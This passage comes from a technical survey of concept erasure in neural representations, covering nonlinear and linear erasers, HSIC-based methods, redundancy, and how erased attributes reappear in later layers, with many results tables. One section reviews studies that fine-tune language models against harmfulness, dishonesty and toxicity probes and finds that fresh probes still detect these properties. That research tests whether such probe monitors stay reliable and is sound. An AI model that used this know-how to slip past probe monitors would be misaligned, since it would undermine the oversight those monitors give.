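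In the other rows, replacing the linear adversary with a nonlinear one hardly helped. The network scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser used, and two mixtures of kernels did no better against it. Even a different polynomial kernel could recover gender after polynomial erasure. Protection against the eraser's own kernel was also uneven, with standard deviations of 11 to 16 points for the polynomial, Gaussian and Laplace erasers.

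Protection against quadratic probes does not guarantee protection against cubic probes. For example, let h have three coordinates and take each of the eight combinations of 1 and −1 equally often, and let the class be 1 when h₁h₂h₃ = 1 and 0 when it is −1. Every coordinate, every square and every product of two coordinates has the same average in both classes. By the equal-means theorem, applied to these features, no quadratic probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A cubic probe can classify every point correctly because it can use h₁h₂h₃ as a feature.

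In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out another gap in kernelized erasure. The eraser defeats only linear probes of its features, so a probe that combines those features nonlinearly may still recover the attribute. Converting the altered features back to h could also weaken the protection, because they need not match the features of any actual vector.

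Erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered profession accuracy on biographies encoded with BERT only from 76.9% to 74.2%, but it also removed very little information about gender. Iskander and colleagues could still predict gender from the erased representations with 97.4% accuracy.

### Projection along a probe's gradient

Gradient-based projection, the method that Iskander and colleagues propose, uses a nonlinear probe directly. It has much in common with gradient reversal, but it moves the finished representation instead of changing the encoder. Let f(h) be the probe's score before the sigmoid, so that f(h) = 0 means a probability of one half. The method replaces h with

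h − f(h)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

where ∇f is the slope of the score at h. For a linear probe without a constant, this is the projection that INLP uses, and h lands exactly on the boundary. For a curved probe it usually lands near it. If f(h) = h₁h₂ and h = (2, 1), the score is 2 and the slope is (1, 2). The new point is (1.6, 0.2), with a score of 0.32.

The step grows with the score, so the most revealing examples move furthest. Gradient reversal with cross-entropy moves those examples least. After each projection, the projection method trains a new probe on the altered vectors and repeats the process.

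Iskander and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer to erase gender from GloVe, which worked far better than the linear and kernelized erasers. The protection partly carried over to a different family of probes, as a Gaussian SVM also did much worse afterwards, with 69.9% accuracy. On BERT representations of biographies, erasure lowered profession accuracy only from 79.9% to 78.8%, but a newly trained network still predicted gender with 69.7% accuracy, about 16 points above chance.

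### Fine-tuning the language model

Post-hoc methods take the encoder's output as given. Adversarial Scrubbing (AdS) instead fine-tunes the language model against a nonlinear adversary, which makes it the closest of these methods to ordinary gradient reversal. FaRM also fine-tunes the model but has no adversary. Its objective uses an estimate of the number of bits needed to describe the representations at a given precision.

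Akbari and colleagues compared these and three other methods on fine-tuned BERT. Before erasure, gender could be predicted from the biographies with 99.4% accuracy. The best of the earlier methods reduced this to roughly 68%, about 14 points above chance. On two collections of tweets, race could still be predicted with roughly 62% and 76% accuracy after applying the best earlier method, compared with 50% and 63% from guessing the majority. AdS and FaRM did no better, so each left substantial information behind.

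Weak testing may explain some of the confidence in the earlier methods. Previous evaluations of AdS and FaRM used the default network from a popular software library, with one hidden layer of 100 units. Akbari and colleagues ran ten probes for each test and reported the highest accuracy. Seven of the probes were Gaussian SVMs with different settings, and three were networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, each with different random initial weights.

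### Measuring dependence without an adversary

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, has no adversary to train. It lowers a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is large when examples with similar representations tend to share the attribute. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K is a table of the similarities between every pair of representations. L is the corresponding table for the attribute, whose entries could be 1 for two examples that share a value and 0 otherwise. H centres both tables by subtracting row and column averages, and the trace sums the products of their matching entries.

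What HSIC detects depends on the choice of similarity. With plain dot products, HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, so it is zero whenever the class means are equal. In the four-point example, where the product of two coordinates gives the class, HSIC is exactly zero with dot products but about 0.05 with the Gaussian similarity e^(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points. Over a whole population, HSIC with a Gaussian similarity is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent.

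HSIC also avoids the problem of a lagging adversary, because it is computed directly for the current encoder at every step. But an estimate from limited data can miss a dependence that is weak or that varies on a scale much finer than the kernel's width.

Obliviator works on finished representations and repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. If labels for the main task are available, it preserves dependence on them too.
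2. It finds functions of the output that correlate with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the input to the next round.

Kernelized erasure uses a kernel to compute fixed features, then removes part of them. Obliviator instead applies the kernel to its output and trains that output until a rich set of functions of it no longer covaries with the attribute.

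With enough rounds, it reduced the accuracy of the best of the ten probes to about that of always guessing the majority class on all three datasets. A larger network with five hidden layers also fell to near chance, even on the examples it was trained on. Accuracy on the training examples is a useful check because a network that size can often memorise labels when the two groups' representations do not overlap.

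### A probe that failed because training was hard

Akbari and colleagues also tried to erase gender in a single step, using an encoder with four hidden layers. Their network probes scored at chance, but an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel scored about 80% on the same representations, so the network probes had failed to detect gender information that remained.

They then applied the second step of Obliviator to reduce the number of dimensions and trained the network probes again. This time the networks did about as well as the SVM. The reduction used only the existing representation, so it could not have added information about gender. The encoder had therefore left the pattern in place, and the networks had failed the first time because it was hard to learn.

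A newly trained probe can therefore miss an attribute that is still readable, even with plenty of data and several restarts. Testing several kinds of probe, and testing again after reducing the representation's dimensionality, makes this less likely.

### What full erasure costs

The last part of the information took the longest to remove. On BERT representations of biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender predictions from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

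The loss of accuracy on the main task varied widely. On a fine-tuned BERT, profession accuracy was still about 85% when gender accuracy had fallen to about 60%. On tweets where race and sentiment were unrelated, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% by the time race accuracy reached 55%. When 80% of the tweets with each sentiment came from one group, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

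Akbari and colleagues found smaller losses with larger language models. When they supplied profession labels, full erasure only slightly reduced the accuracy of predicting profession from the representations of DeepSeek, a 7-billion-parameter model. They argue that the trade-off therefore depends partly on how a particular model mixes gender and profession, and not just on how the two are related in the world. This seems persuasive, since the biographies were the same for every model.

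### An eraser that reconstructs its input

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses HSIC to remove the attribute but preserves everything else differently. An encoder turns the representation h into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct h from the code and the true attribute z. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between the code and z.

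The decoder receives z separately, so the code does not need to contain it. But the code must contain everything else that the decoder needs. Simai and colleagues make this exact with an identity that holds whenever the code is independent of z:

I(h; code) = H(h | z) − H(h | code, z)

I(h; code) is the information the code contains about h, and H(h | z) is the uncertainty about h that remains once z is known. The encoder cannot change H(h | z). Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, so the code retains as much information about h as any independent code could.

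The resulting guarantee of "perfect nonlinear guardedness" rests on several conditions:

- h is a function of z and some other factor u, and different pairs of z and u always give different h.
- u is independent of z. This fails if, for example, u includes a profession that men and women enter at different rates.
- The decoder reconstructs h perfectly.
- The code is exactly independent of z over the whole population.

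The last condition already means that no probe can predict the attribute from the code. The theorem adds that such a code need not lose any other information. It does not show that training will produce independence, and Simai and colleagues say explicitly that training might not.

In their experiments, the method preserved much more accuracy on the main task than Obliviator did. They measured leakage with networks that had five hidden layers and took the highest accuracy over three restarts. The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. It gives two figures for Obliviator, the first without profession labels and the second with them. The autoencoder never used these labels.

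| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

For each method, they trained five versions and reported the one with the best trade-off, so the absolute figures are probably a little optimistic. The gap on BERT is at least 13 points, too large for this selection to explain easily.

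Other probes recovered somewhat more information. On tweets from the task of predicting whether the author mentioned another user, a network with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, with 57.3%. Always guessing the most common label gives 50.1%.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence without a probe. They computed HSIC on new data, then recomputed it 500 times with the attribute labels shuffled. The test rejects independence if the true labels give a higher value than about 95% of the shuffles. If the data are independent, the test should still reject independence about one time in 20.

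With 1,000 tweets per test, none of 20 tests detected dependence. With 5,000, 13 of 20 detected it on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. Some dependence therefore remained, so the trained model did not meet the independence condition of its guarantee. The remaining dependence was weak, since HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 on both datasets.

### Information in principle and information a probe can use

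These results make more sense with two meanings of "information" kept apart. Shannon's mutual information measures how far the best conceivable predictor, with unlimited data and computation, could lower the cross-entropy on the attribute. Usable information restricts the choice to one family of probes. For a balanced attribute it is

0.693 − the lowest loss that any probe in the family can reach

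In the four-point example, the usable information is zero for linear probes and 0.693 for quadratic ones, and the Shannon information is also 0.693.

Processing a representation cannot add Shannon information about the attribute, but it can make the existing information easier to use. In Akbari and colleagues' single-step experiment, reducing the dimensions raised the network probes' accuracy from chance to about 80%. The networks could already have represented a suitable boundary before the reduction, but training had not found it. In practice, then, the relevant family is the set of probes that training can reach.

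The reverse also happens, where an attribute becomes harder to extract but remains almost completely readable. In Iskander and colleagues' tests on BERT's representations of biographies, R-LACE lowered the network's accuracy at predicting gender by less than one point. But a score for how easily a probe can extract gender, based on how well its predictions compress the labels, fell from 30.8 to 13.3.

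HSIC has a similar weakness. Simai and colleagues show that multiplying a representation by a tiny number pushes HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel towards zero without removing any information, since dividing by the same number restores the representation. Both Obliviator and the autoencoder therefore rescale their outputs before computing HSIC.

An attacker who knows the transformation can undo it and read the attribute more accurately. Simai and colleagues tested an existing method that alters a language model's hidden states so that toxic and non-toxic prompts have matching averages and covariances. Newly trained probes identified toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy before the change and 71.3% after it. When the researchers undid the transformation first, accuracy was 84.9%.

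### Different prompts give different hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights. Training these networks therefore removes almost no information in Shannon's sense.

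The proof has three main steps.

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume.
2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights separates them, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the same holds for all pairs at once.
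3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training for any finite number of steps therefore leaves the probability at zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that gave the same state in any of the models they tested. The smallest distance between states in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. An algorithm with access to the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

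If the prompt determines an attribute, such as whether a certain name appears in it, then the last hidden state determines it too. The prompt only provides evidence about other attributes, such as the author's gender, but the hidden state preserves all of that evidence. In both cases, the state can be statistically independent of the attribute only if the prompt is.

The result does not automatically apply to gradient reversal, because Nikolaou and colleagues prove the third step for gradient descent on the usual prediction loss, and a reversed gradient gives a different update. The proof may well extend to gradient reversal, but someone would have to check that the new update cannot collapse regions of weight space. The theorem also does not cover networks with non-smooth activations or any separate eraser added after the transformer.

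More importantly, the proof counts two states as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place, and no practical probe could learn to use such small differences from a few thousand examples. The theorem rules out perfect removal in principle for these networks, but the attribute could still be very hard to read.

### Whether removing the linear part is enough

If later layers use mostly linear features, an attribute that only a nonlinear probe can recover might not matter to someone who cares only about the model's own behaviour. The structure of networks gives this objection some support, since a final classifier is often linear and even a hidden layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input.

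Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on GloVe also supports this. They measured how much closer male names were than female names to science words, relative to arts words. The score fell from 1.56 to 0.74 after linear erasure and to between 0.71 and 0.75 after nonlinear erasure. The association had weakened by about half, although a small network could still predict gender with 97% accuracy.

But their nonlinear erasers had removed hardly any more than the linear one. Iskander and colleagues ran a similar test with gradient-based projection, which did remove more. On the science and art comparison, the score fell from 1.63 to 0.77 with R-LACE and to 0.19 with gradient-based projection. On mathematics and art, the two methods gave similar scores, 0.80 and 0.73.

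The table also gives the true-positive-rate gap, in percentage points, as a measure of how a classifier's behaviour changed. This gap is the difference between two groups in how often the classifier correctly recognises a given profession or sentiment, combined over all the labels.

| Data | No erasure | INLP | R-LACE | Kernelized | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies in BERT | 15.6 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
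| Biographies in RoBERTa | 19.3 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| Biographies in fine-tuned BERT | 13.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Tweets in DeepMoji | 30.2 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 29.3 | 9.2 |

Linear removal was nearly enough on RoBERTa and the tweets, where the better linear method achieved about 80% or more of the reduction that gradient-based projection did. It was clearly inadequate on the original BERT, where the better linear method achieved about a third of the reduction, and on fine-tuned BERT, where it achieved about a fifth.

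These gaps are indirect evidence because gradient-based projection changes the representation in ways besides removing gender, and some of those changes could affect the gap. The comparison also doesn't identify which features the classifier used.

A deeper network can also use the information that linear erasure leaves. The network that recovered gender from GloVe with 97% accuracy had just one hidden layer, and a transformer's later layers contain similar hidden layers, usually much wider. One of these could turn a nonlinear trace into a linear feature that every layer after it can use. Whether it does depends on its training, and retraining the later layers after erasure makes this more likely if the attribute helps with the main task. Linear removal is therefore safer just before a final linear classifier than in the middle of a deep network.

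## Attributes carried by several directions and layers

An attribute can also survive because the network carries it in more than one place. A representation is redundant for an attribute if each of several coordinates is enough to predict the attribute, and a network is redundant if each of several layers is. Removing one copy leaves the others, so a newly trained probe, even a linear one, can still predict the attribute.

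*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case in AION-1, a network trained on galaxy images and brightness measurements. AION-1's first block contains twelve attention heads, which move information between parts of the input and each output 64 numbers. The study used linear probes on these heads to predict how widely a galaxy's light is spread, and scored them by R², the share of the attribute's variance that a probe accounts for. A probe on the best head reached 0.767. A probe on the other eleven reached 0.771, so deleting the best head would have left the attribute about as readable as it was from that head. A probe on all twelve reached 0.891, and leaving out any head except the best one lowered R² by at most 0.006.

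### An attribute in two noisy coordinates

A small example shows what redundancy means for a linear adversary. Let h have two coordinates and let the two classes be equally common. Class 1 has mean (1, 1) and class 0 has mean (−1, −1). Both have independent normal noise, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. A linear probe with b = 0 and positive weights is then right with probability

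Φ((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + 4w₂²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights divide each coordinate's gap between the class means by its noise variance. The gaps are equal here, so the best weights are (1, 0.25), and the probe relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate.

| What the probe reads | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 86.8% |
| First coordinate only | 84.1% |
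| Second coordinate only | 69.1% |
| What remains after deleting the direction (1, 0.25) | 64.5% |
| What remains after deleting the direction (1, 1) | 50% |

Deleting the direction (1, 0.25) makes the best probe useless, but a new probe still gets 64.5% accuracy because the class means differ along (1, 1) and part of that difference survives the deletion. Deleting (1, 1) makes the means equal. In this example the two classes then have identical distributions, so nonlinear probes fail too.

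Linear removal requires only that the class means coincide, so the direction to remove is the difference between them. An adversary's weights generally point in a different direction, because they depend on both the class separation and the noise in each direction. The two directions agree if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but real representations vary much more in some directions than in others.

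Gradient reversal pushes h along the adversary's weights, so it closes the gaps at different speeds. If the adversary is always optimal, the noise keeps its shape, and the pushes move the class means directly, the first gap shrinks at four times the relative rate of the second. When the first gap has fallen to 10% of its original size, the second is still at 56%. The best probe's weights have then turned by about 40°, from mostly along the first coordinate to mostly along the second. This new probe is right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for a probe that kept the old weights.

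If training continues and the adversary keeps adjusting as the direction that separates the classes turns, both gaps go to zero. Gradient reversal can therefore remove a redundant attribute, but only if the adversary adjusts in this way. If it keeps using only the coordinate it learned first, its accuracy will approach chance while the class can still be predicted from the other coordinate.

### Three ways to delete the attribute afterwards

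Post-hoc erasers have to choose their directions explicitly, which makes them a useful yardstick for how many directions an attribute really needs.

**INLP** (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction given by its weights, and repeats with a new probe. In the two-coordinate example, the first step deletes (1, 0.25) and the second deletes the only remaining direction, so every representation becomes zero. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for an attribute with two values, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so each round removes at most one dimension.

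**R-LACE** uses a minimax game with a linear adversary to find the direction whose removal most increases the best classifier's loss. The set of projections is hard to search because a projection either deletes a direction or leaves it alone. R-LACE therefore allows partial deletions during training, which makes the set convex, and alternates gradient steps for the classifier and the eraser. In the example, the best direction to delete is (1, 1).

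**LEACE** calculates its answer directly. Let μ be the mean of h, let Σ be its covariance matrix, and let c be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of h and a two-valued attribute z. LEACE replaces h with

r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

The formula corresponds to three steps:

1. Whiten the data, which means subtracting the mean and rescaling so that the variance is the same in every direction.
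2. Project out the direction that correlates with z. After whitening, this is both the direction of the best least-squares probe and the direction between the class means.
3. Undo the whitening.

The fraction is a single number, a rescaled version of the best least-squares prediction of z. The vector c is parallel to the difference between the class means. LEACE thus uses the best probe's weights to decide how far to move each point, and moves it along the difference of means. In the example the formula becomes

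r(h) = h − (0.8h₁ + 0.2h₂) · (1, 1)

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are in the same ratio as 1 and 0.25.

Deleting (1, 1) by an ordinary perpendicular projection would also make the means equal, but the average squared change would be 4.5, compared with 3.6 for LEACE. A perpendicular projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line, but LEACE can do better by using a different line, because linear guardedness fixes only the direction that must be removed. *LEACE* proves that its formula gives the smallest average squared change of any linear eraser, including those that add a constant, and that the same eraser is best for a family of distance measures. Both projections keep the same information, h₁ − h₂. The smaller change matters when later layers depend on representations being similar to the original ones.

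For an attribute with k values, c becomes a matrix with one column per value, and LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions. LEACE also works for continuous attributes if squared error is the only loss that matters, and Zhang and colleagues used it this way on galaxies.

### Why repeated projection needs so many directions

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from their INLP experiments that gender in word vectors occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Two years later, in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that removing one direction was enough. On GloVe word vectors, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to almost 50% by removing one direction, while accuracy was still above the majority rate after INLP removed 20. On BERT's representations of biographies, removing one direction left gender accuracy at 52.5% with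 R-LACE, slightly below the majority rate, and at 99.0% with INLP, which needed about 100 directions to match R-LACE's result.

INLP finds many directions along which a linear classifier can predict gender, but linearly guarding gender doesn't require deleting them all. By the equal-means theorem, a two-valued attribute is linearly guarded when its two class means are equal. Deleting the one direction that joins the means makes them equal, however many coordinates contain the attribute.

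Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* why INLP can choose such a poor direction to delete. INLP often uses a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. Points at the edges of the classes determine that gap and interior points hardly affect it, whereas the class means depend on every point. If most of a class lies far from its edge, deleting the classifier's direction can leave most of the two classes well apart. When many boundaries separate the classes almost perfectly, a few borderline examples can determine which boundary the classifier picks.

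Mean projection removes the difference between the class means. It took one projection to remove linearly readable gender information from GloVe embeddings, while INLP needed 10 to 15. The gap in the number of projections is larger for attributes with many values. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* compares the methods on BERT, and the table gives the number of projections each used.

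| Attribute | Number of values | INLP | Mean projection and LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 240 | 12 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 765 | 45 |
| Syntactic dependency | 41 | 779 | 41 |

For coarse parts of speech, a new linear probe scored 33.9% after INLP, 24.1% after mean projection and 25.9% after LEACE. Always guessing the most common label scored 31.8%. Mean projection and LEACE therefore removed at least as much as INLP, with smaller edits. INLP's extra deletions can damage features that the main task needs.

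GPT-2, an early language model, shows the same contrast halfway through its layers. Deleting a linear classifier's direction only lowers a new classifier's accuracy at distinguishing sentences about men from sentences about women from 95% to 90%. Deleting an adversarially trained direction lowers it to about 50%. The two directions are about 53° apart. The classifier's direction separates the two kinds of sentence most cleanly, while the adversarial direction is the one along which they differ most. Deleting the adversarial direction also changes GPT-2's choice between "he" and "she" much more than deleting the classifier's direction does.

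A better classifier would not help INLP match R-LACE. In the two-coordinate example, (1, 0.25) is the best possible probe but the wrong direction to delete. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, where INLP first deletes the direction of the best regression weights, which generally differs from the covariance direction that should be deleted. They also prove that INLP is optimal if each round deletes the direction with the greatest covariance instead of the one that predicts best. In the example, it would then delete (1, 1) in the first round.

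After mean projection, a linear probe's accuracy can stay high if a few extreme points make the class means equal, as in the earlier example with outliers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose deleting the difference between two Tukey medians, which are centre points with many examples on every side. Any linear classifier must then make at least n / (d + 1) errors, rounded up, where n is the size of the smaller class and d is the number of dimensions. For 7,500 words and 300 dimensions, that is only 25 errors. They also show that for some datasets no single projection can guarantee more than a constant multiple of this number. Removing one direction can therefore always bring a linear probe's loss to chance, but for some datasets no single direction does the same for its accuracy.

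### Whether the attribute moves during training

A post-hoc eraser works on a fixed target, whereas in gradient reversal the direction that reveals the attribute may turn as the encoder changes.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with gradient reversal. They fine-tuned BERT to predict professions from biographies, with a linear adversary for gender behind a gradient-reversal layer. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance. A newly trained classifier then predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy, compared with 96.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the adversary a hidden layer of 300 units did not help, and a new classifier still reached 99.6%. These figures are averages over five runs, with little variation between runs.

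The new classifier must have been using mostly linear information, because the same test gave 52.5% after R-LACE, an eraser that leaves plenty of nonlinear information behind. The equal-means theorem doesn't explain this failure. An optimal linear adversary would have found the difference between the class means and kept pushing the encoder to remove it, so the actual adversary was very far from optimal. The result would be the same whether the direction turned faster than the adversary could follow or barely moved while the adversary trained too slowly.

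*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) measures the turning, though in a different kind of training. Its experiments fine-tuned language models to give less harmful or more honest answers, using the scores of probes on the hidden states as the training signal. After each model update, a single linear probe trained for 2,000 more steps on labelled examples, starting from its current weights, so it had far more time to adapt than an ordinary adversary. Over 50 updates, the linear probes for harmfulness turned by up to about 90°.

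Linear probes trained from scratch on the finished models could still recover the property. The table gives their AUROC on held-out examples at the best layer in each case. The fine-tuning in the last column used one linear probe per layer.

| Model | Property | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 |
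| Qwen3-14B | Dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The study also trained a new probe at every layer after every update, and harmfulness stayed readable at almost every layer. Results from the best layer alone could hide a loss of readability at layer 19, which supplied the training signal in the harmfulness experiments.

This was not a failed attempt at removal, because the goal was better behaviour and the loss was one-sided. If s is the probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, the loss is

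max(0, 1 + s)

The one-sided loss pushes any token with a score above −1 towards the harmless side until it reaches −1, whichever class the token belongs to, whereas gradient reversal pushes the two classes towards each other. Because making the classes overlap does not lower the one-sided loss, a fresh probe should still be able to separate them. The finding about speed still applies to gradient reversal, in that a probe's direction can change almost completely within a few dozen updates without the attribute becoming much harder to read.

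Even a 90° turn in the probe's direction doesn't prove that the network has moved the attribute to new coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, the best probe turned by 40° only because one copy faded faster than the other. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and many different probes can do well on a redundant representation. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten linear probes for toxicity on different examples from the same layer of an unchanged model, and the probes' directions had low similarity to each other. Separating these explanations would require tracking both the difference between the class means and the probe's weights.

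Wehner and Fritz also fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B with a penalty on the toxicity score of a fixed probe. After fine-tuning, newly trained probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.973 with the penalty, compared with 0.958 without it. The penalty was again one-sided, and each condition had only one run. Still, this result is expected if several directions carry toxicity information and training acts on only one of them.

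### How a later layer can rebuild an erased attribute

Even if an eraser removes all linearly readable information about an attribute at one layer, the next layer can compute new features from what remains. These features can make the attribute linearly readable again in at least two ways.

A nonlinear layer can make an attribute linearly readable even if it was not linearly readable in the previous layer. In the four-point example, the coordinates h₁ and h₂ are equal in class 1 and opposite in class 0. If the next layer has two units that output max(0, h₁ + h₂) and max(0, −h₁ − h₂), their outputs sum to 2 for both points in class 1 and to 0 for both points in class 0. A linear probe on this layer can therefore classify all four points correctly, although no linear probe on the previous layer could lower its loss below chance.

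An attention layer can also make an attribute readable again by combining tokens in new proportions. Suppose an eraser removes the attribute only from the average of two tokens, leaving a in one token and −a in the other, where a is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The average is then always zero, but if the next layer gives the tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the result is 0.5a, which reveals the class. This recovery doesn't depend on a nonlinear trace, because each token still contained the attribute in linear form.

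Both arguments establish only that a return is possible. Whether a given network does it depends on its weights, so the question needs experiments.

Zhang and colleagues found that erased information returned almost completely in AION-1. They fitted a LEACE eraser for spatial extent to the average of the tokens leaving the first block, then applied it to every token. This reduced the probe's R² on the average from 0.903 to 0, but right after the attention step in the second block, R² was 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect at either point. The second mechanism seems likelier because the eraser had removed the information only from the tokens' average before attention operated on them, but Zhang and colleagues stress that their measurements do not show how the information returned.

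A later layer can make an erased attribute readable again without repairing everything the erasure disturbed. At the end of the encoder, a linear probe for redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance, reached an R² of 0.918 with no eraser, 0.908 with the shuffled-label eraser and 0.865 with the actual eraser.

In BERT, deleted information does not always return in later layers. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to delete coarse parts of speech at one layer, let BERT continue, and trained linear probes on the later layers. When the word in question was unmasked, deletion at one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for deletion in the second half of the network.

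When a mask hid the word, the pattern reversed, and information deleted early was harder to recover. After deletion at the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, not far above the chance level of 31.8%. INLP deletes so many directions that these low scores may partly reflect general damage rather than a lasting loss of part-of-speech information. In a few cases, probes on later layers did better after deletion than before it.

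### Erasing at every layer

If a later layer can rebuild the attribute, an obvious response is to erase it there too. Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduces, applies an eraser to the input of every layer:

1. Compute the representations that enter the first layer.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to them and apply it.
3. Run the layer on the erased representations.
4. Fit a new eraser to the output, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

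The order matters because each erasure changes the class means in all later layers. An eraser fitted to the original network would be based on the old difference between class means and could miss the new one. Storing the representations between steps took up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments. They can be recomputed instead, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

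*LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The table gives the resulting loss at predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The random control deletes the same number of random directions at each layer. SAL is another linear eraser that also makes the class means equal but does not allow for correlations between features. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its overall frequency.

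| Model | No erasure | Random | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Random deletion hardly mattered, so the number of deleted dimensions can't explain the large losses. But the losses reflect more than the importance of parts of speech. LEACE and SAL both remove all linear information about parts of speech, yet SAL did much more harm, so the extra harm must come from other changes to the representations. LEACE probably causes some harm of this kind too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies, which uses no context. This is probably because the scrubbed layers received inputs unlike any they had been trained on, and each erasure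 added to the mismatch.

### Gender in speech recognition

Scrubbing guarantees that linear probes fail at the input of each layer, on the data used for fitting, but a layer can still rebuild the attribute before the next eraser acts. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, tested for this in two speech-recognition networks, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. They scrubbed the speaker's gender from every layer and trained probes before and after each layer, using representations averaged over each recording.

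Linear probes scored close to chance on the erased inputs at every layer, but recovered gender almost completely from the outputs of the early layers. A small nonlinear probe could also recover much of the gender information from the erased inputs to these early layers, which fits the idea that the layers convert nonlinearly encoded information into a linearly readable form. This effect weakened in later layers, and the last two layers did not make gender linearly readable again.

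The difference between early and late layers seems to depend on where in the recording the networks encode gender. Krishnan and colleagues trained separate linear probes at ten evenly spaced moments. In the early layers, the probes could identify the speaker's gender at almost every moment. In the last four layers, they could do so only at the first and last moments, and a probe trained on one of these also worked on the other. The two moments apparently share a direction, so one eraser can remove gender from both. In the early layers, an eraser fitted to all moments together may equalize the class means overall but leave them different at particular moments. An attention layer could use these differences, as in the two-token example.

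The table gives the word error rate, in percent, on two collections of recorded speech.

| Network | Collection | Original | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Librispeech | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| HuBERT | Librispeech | 2.07 | 2.90 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight in most cases. That is fair for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on Librispeech. The table has no control with random directions, so we can't tell whether the extra errors came from losing the gender information or from the edits themselves.

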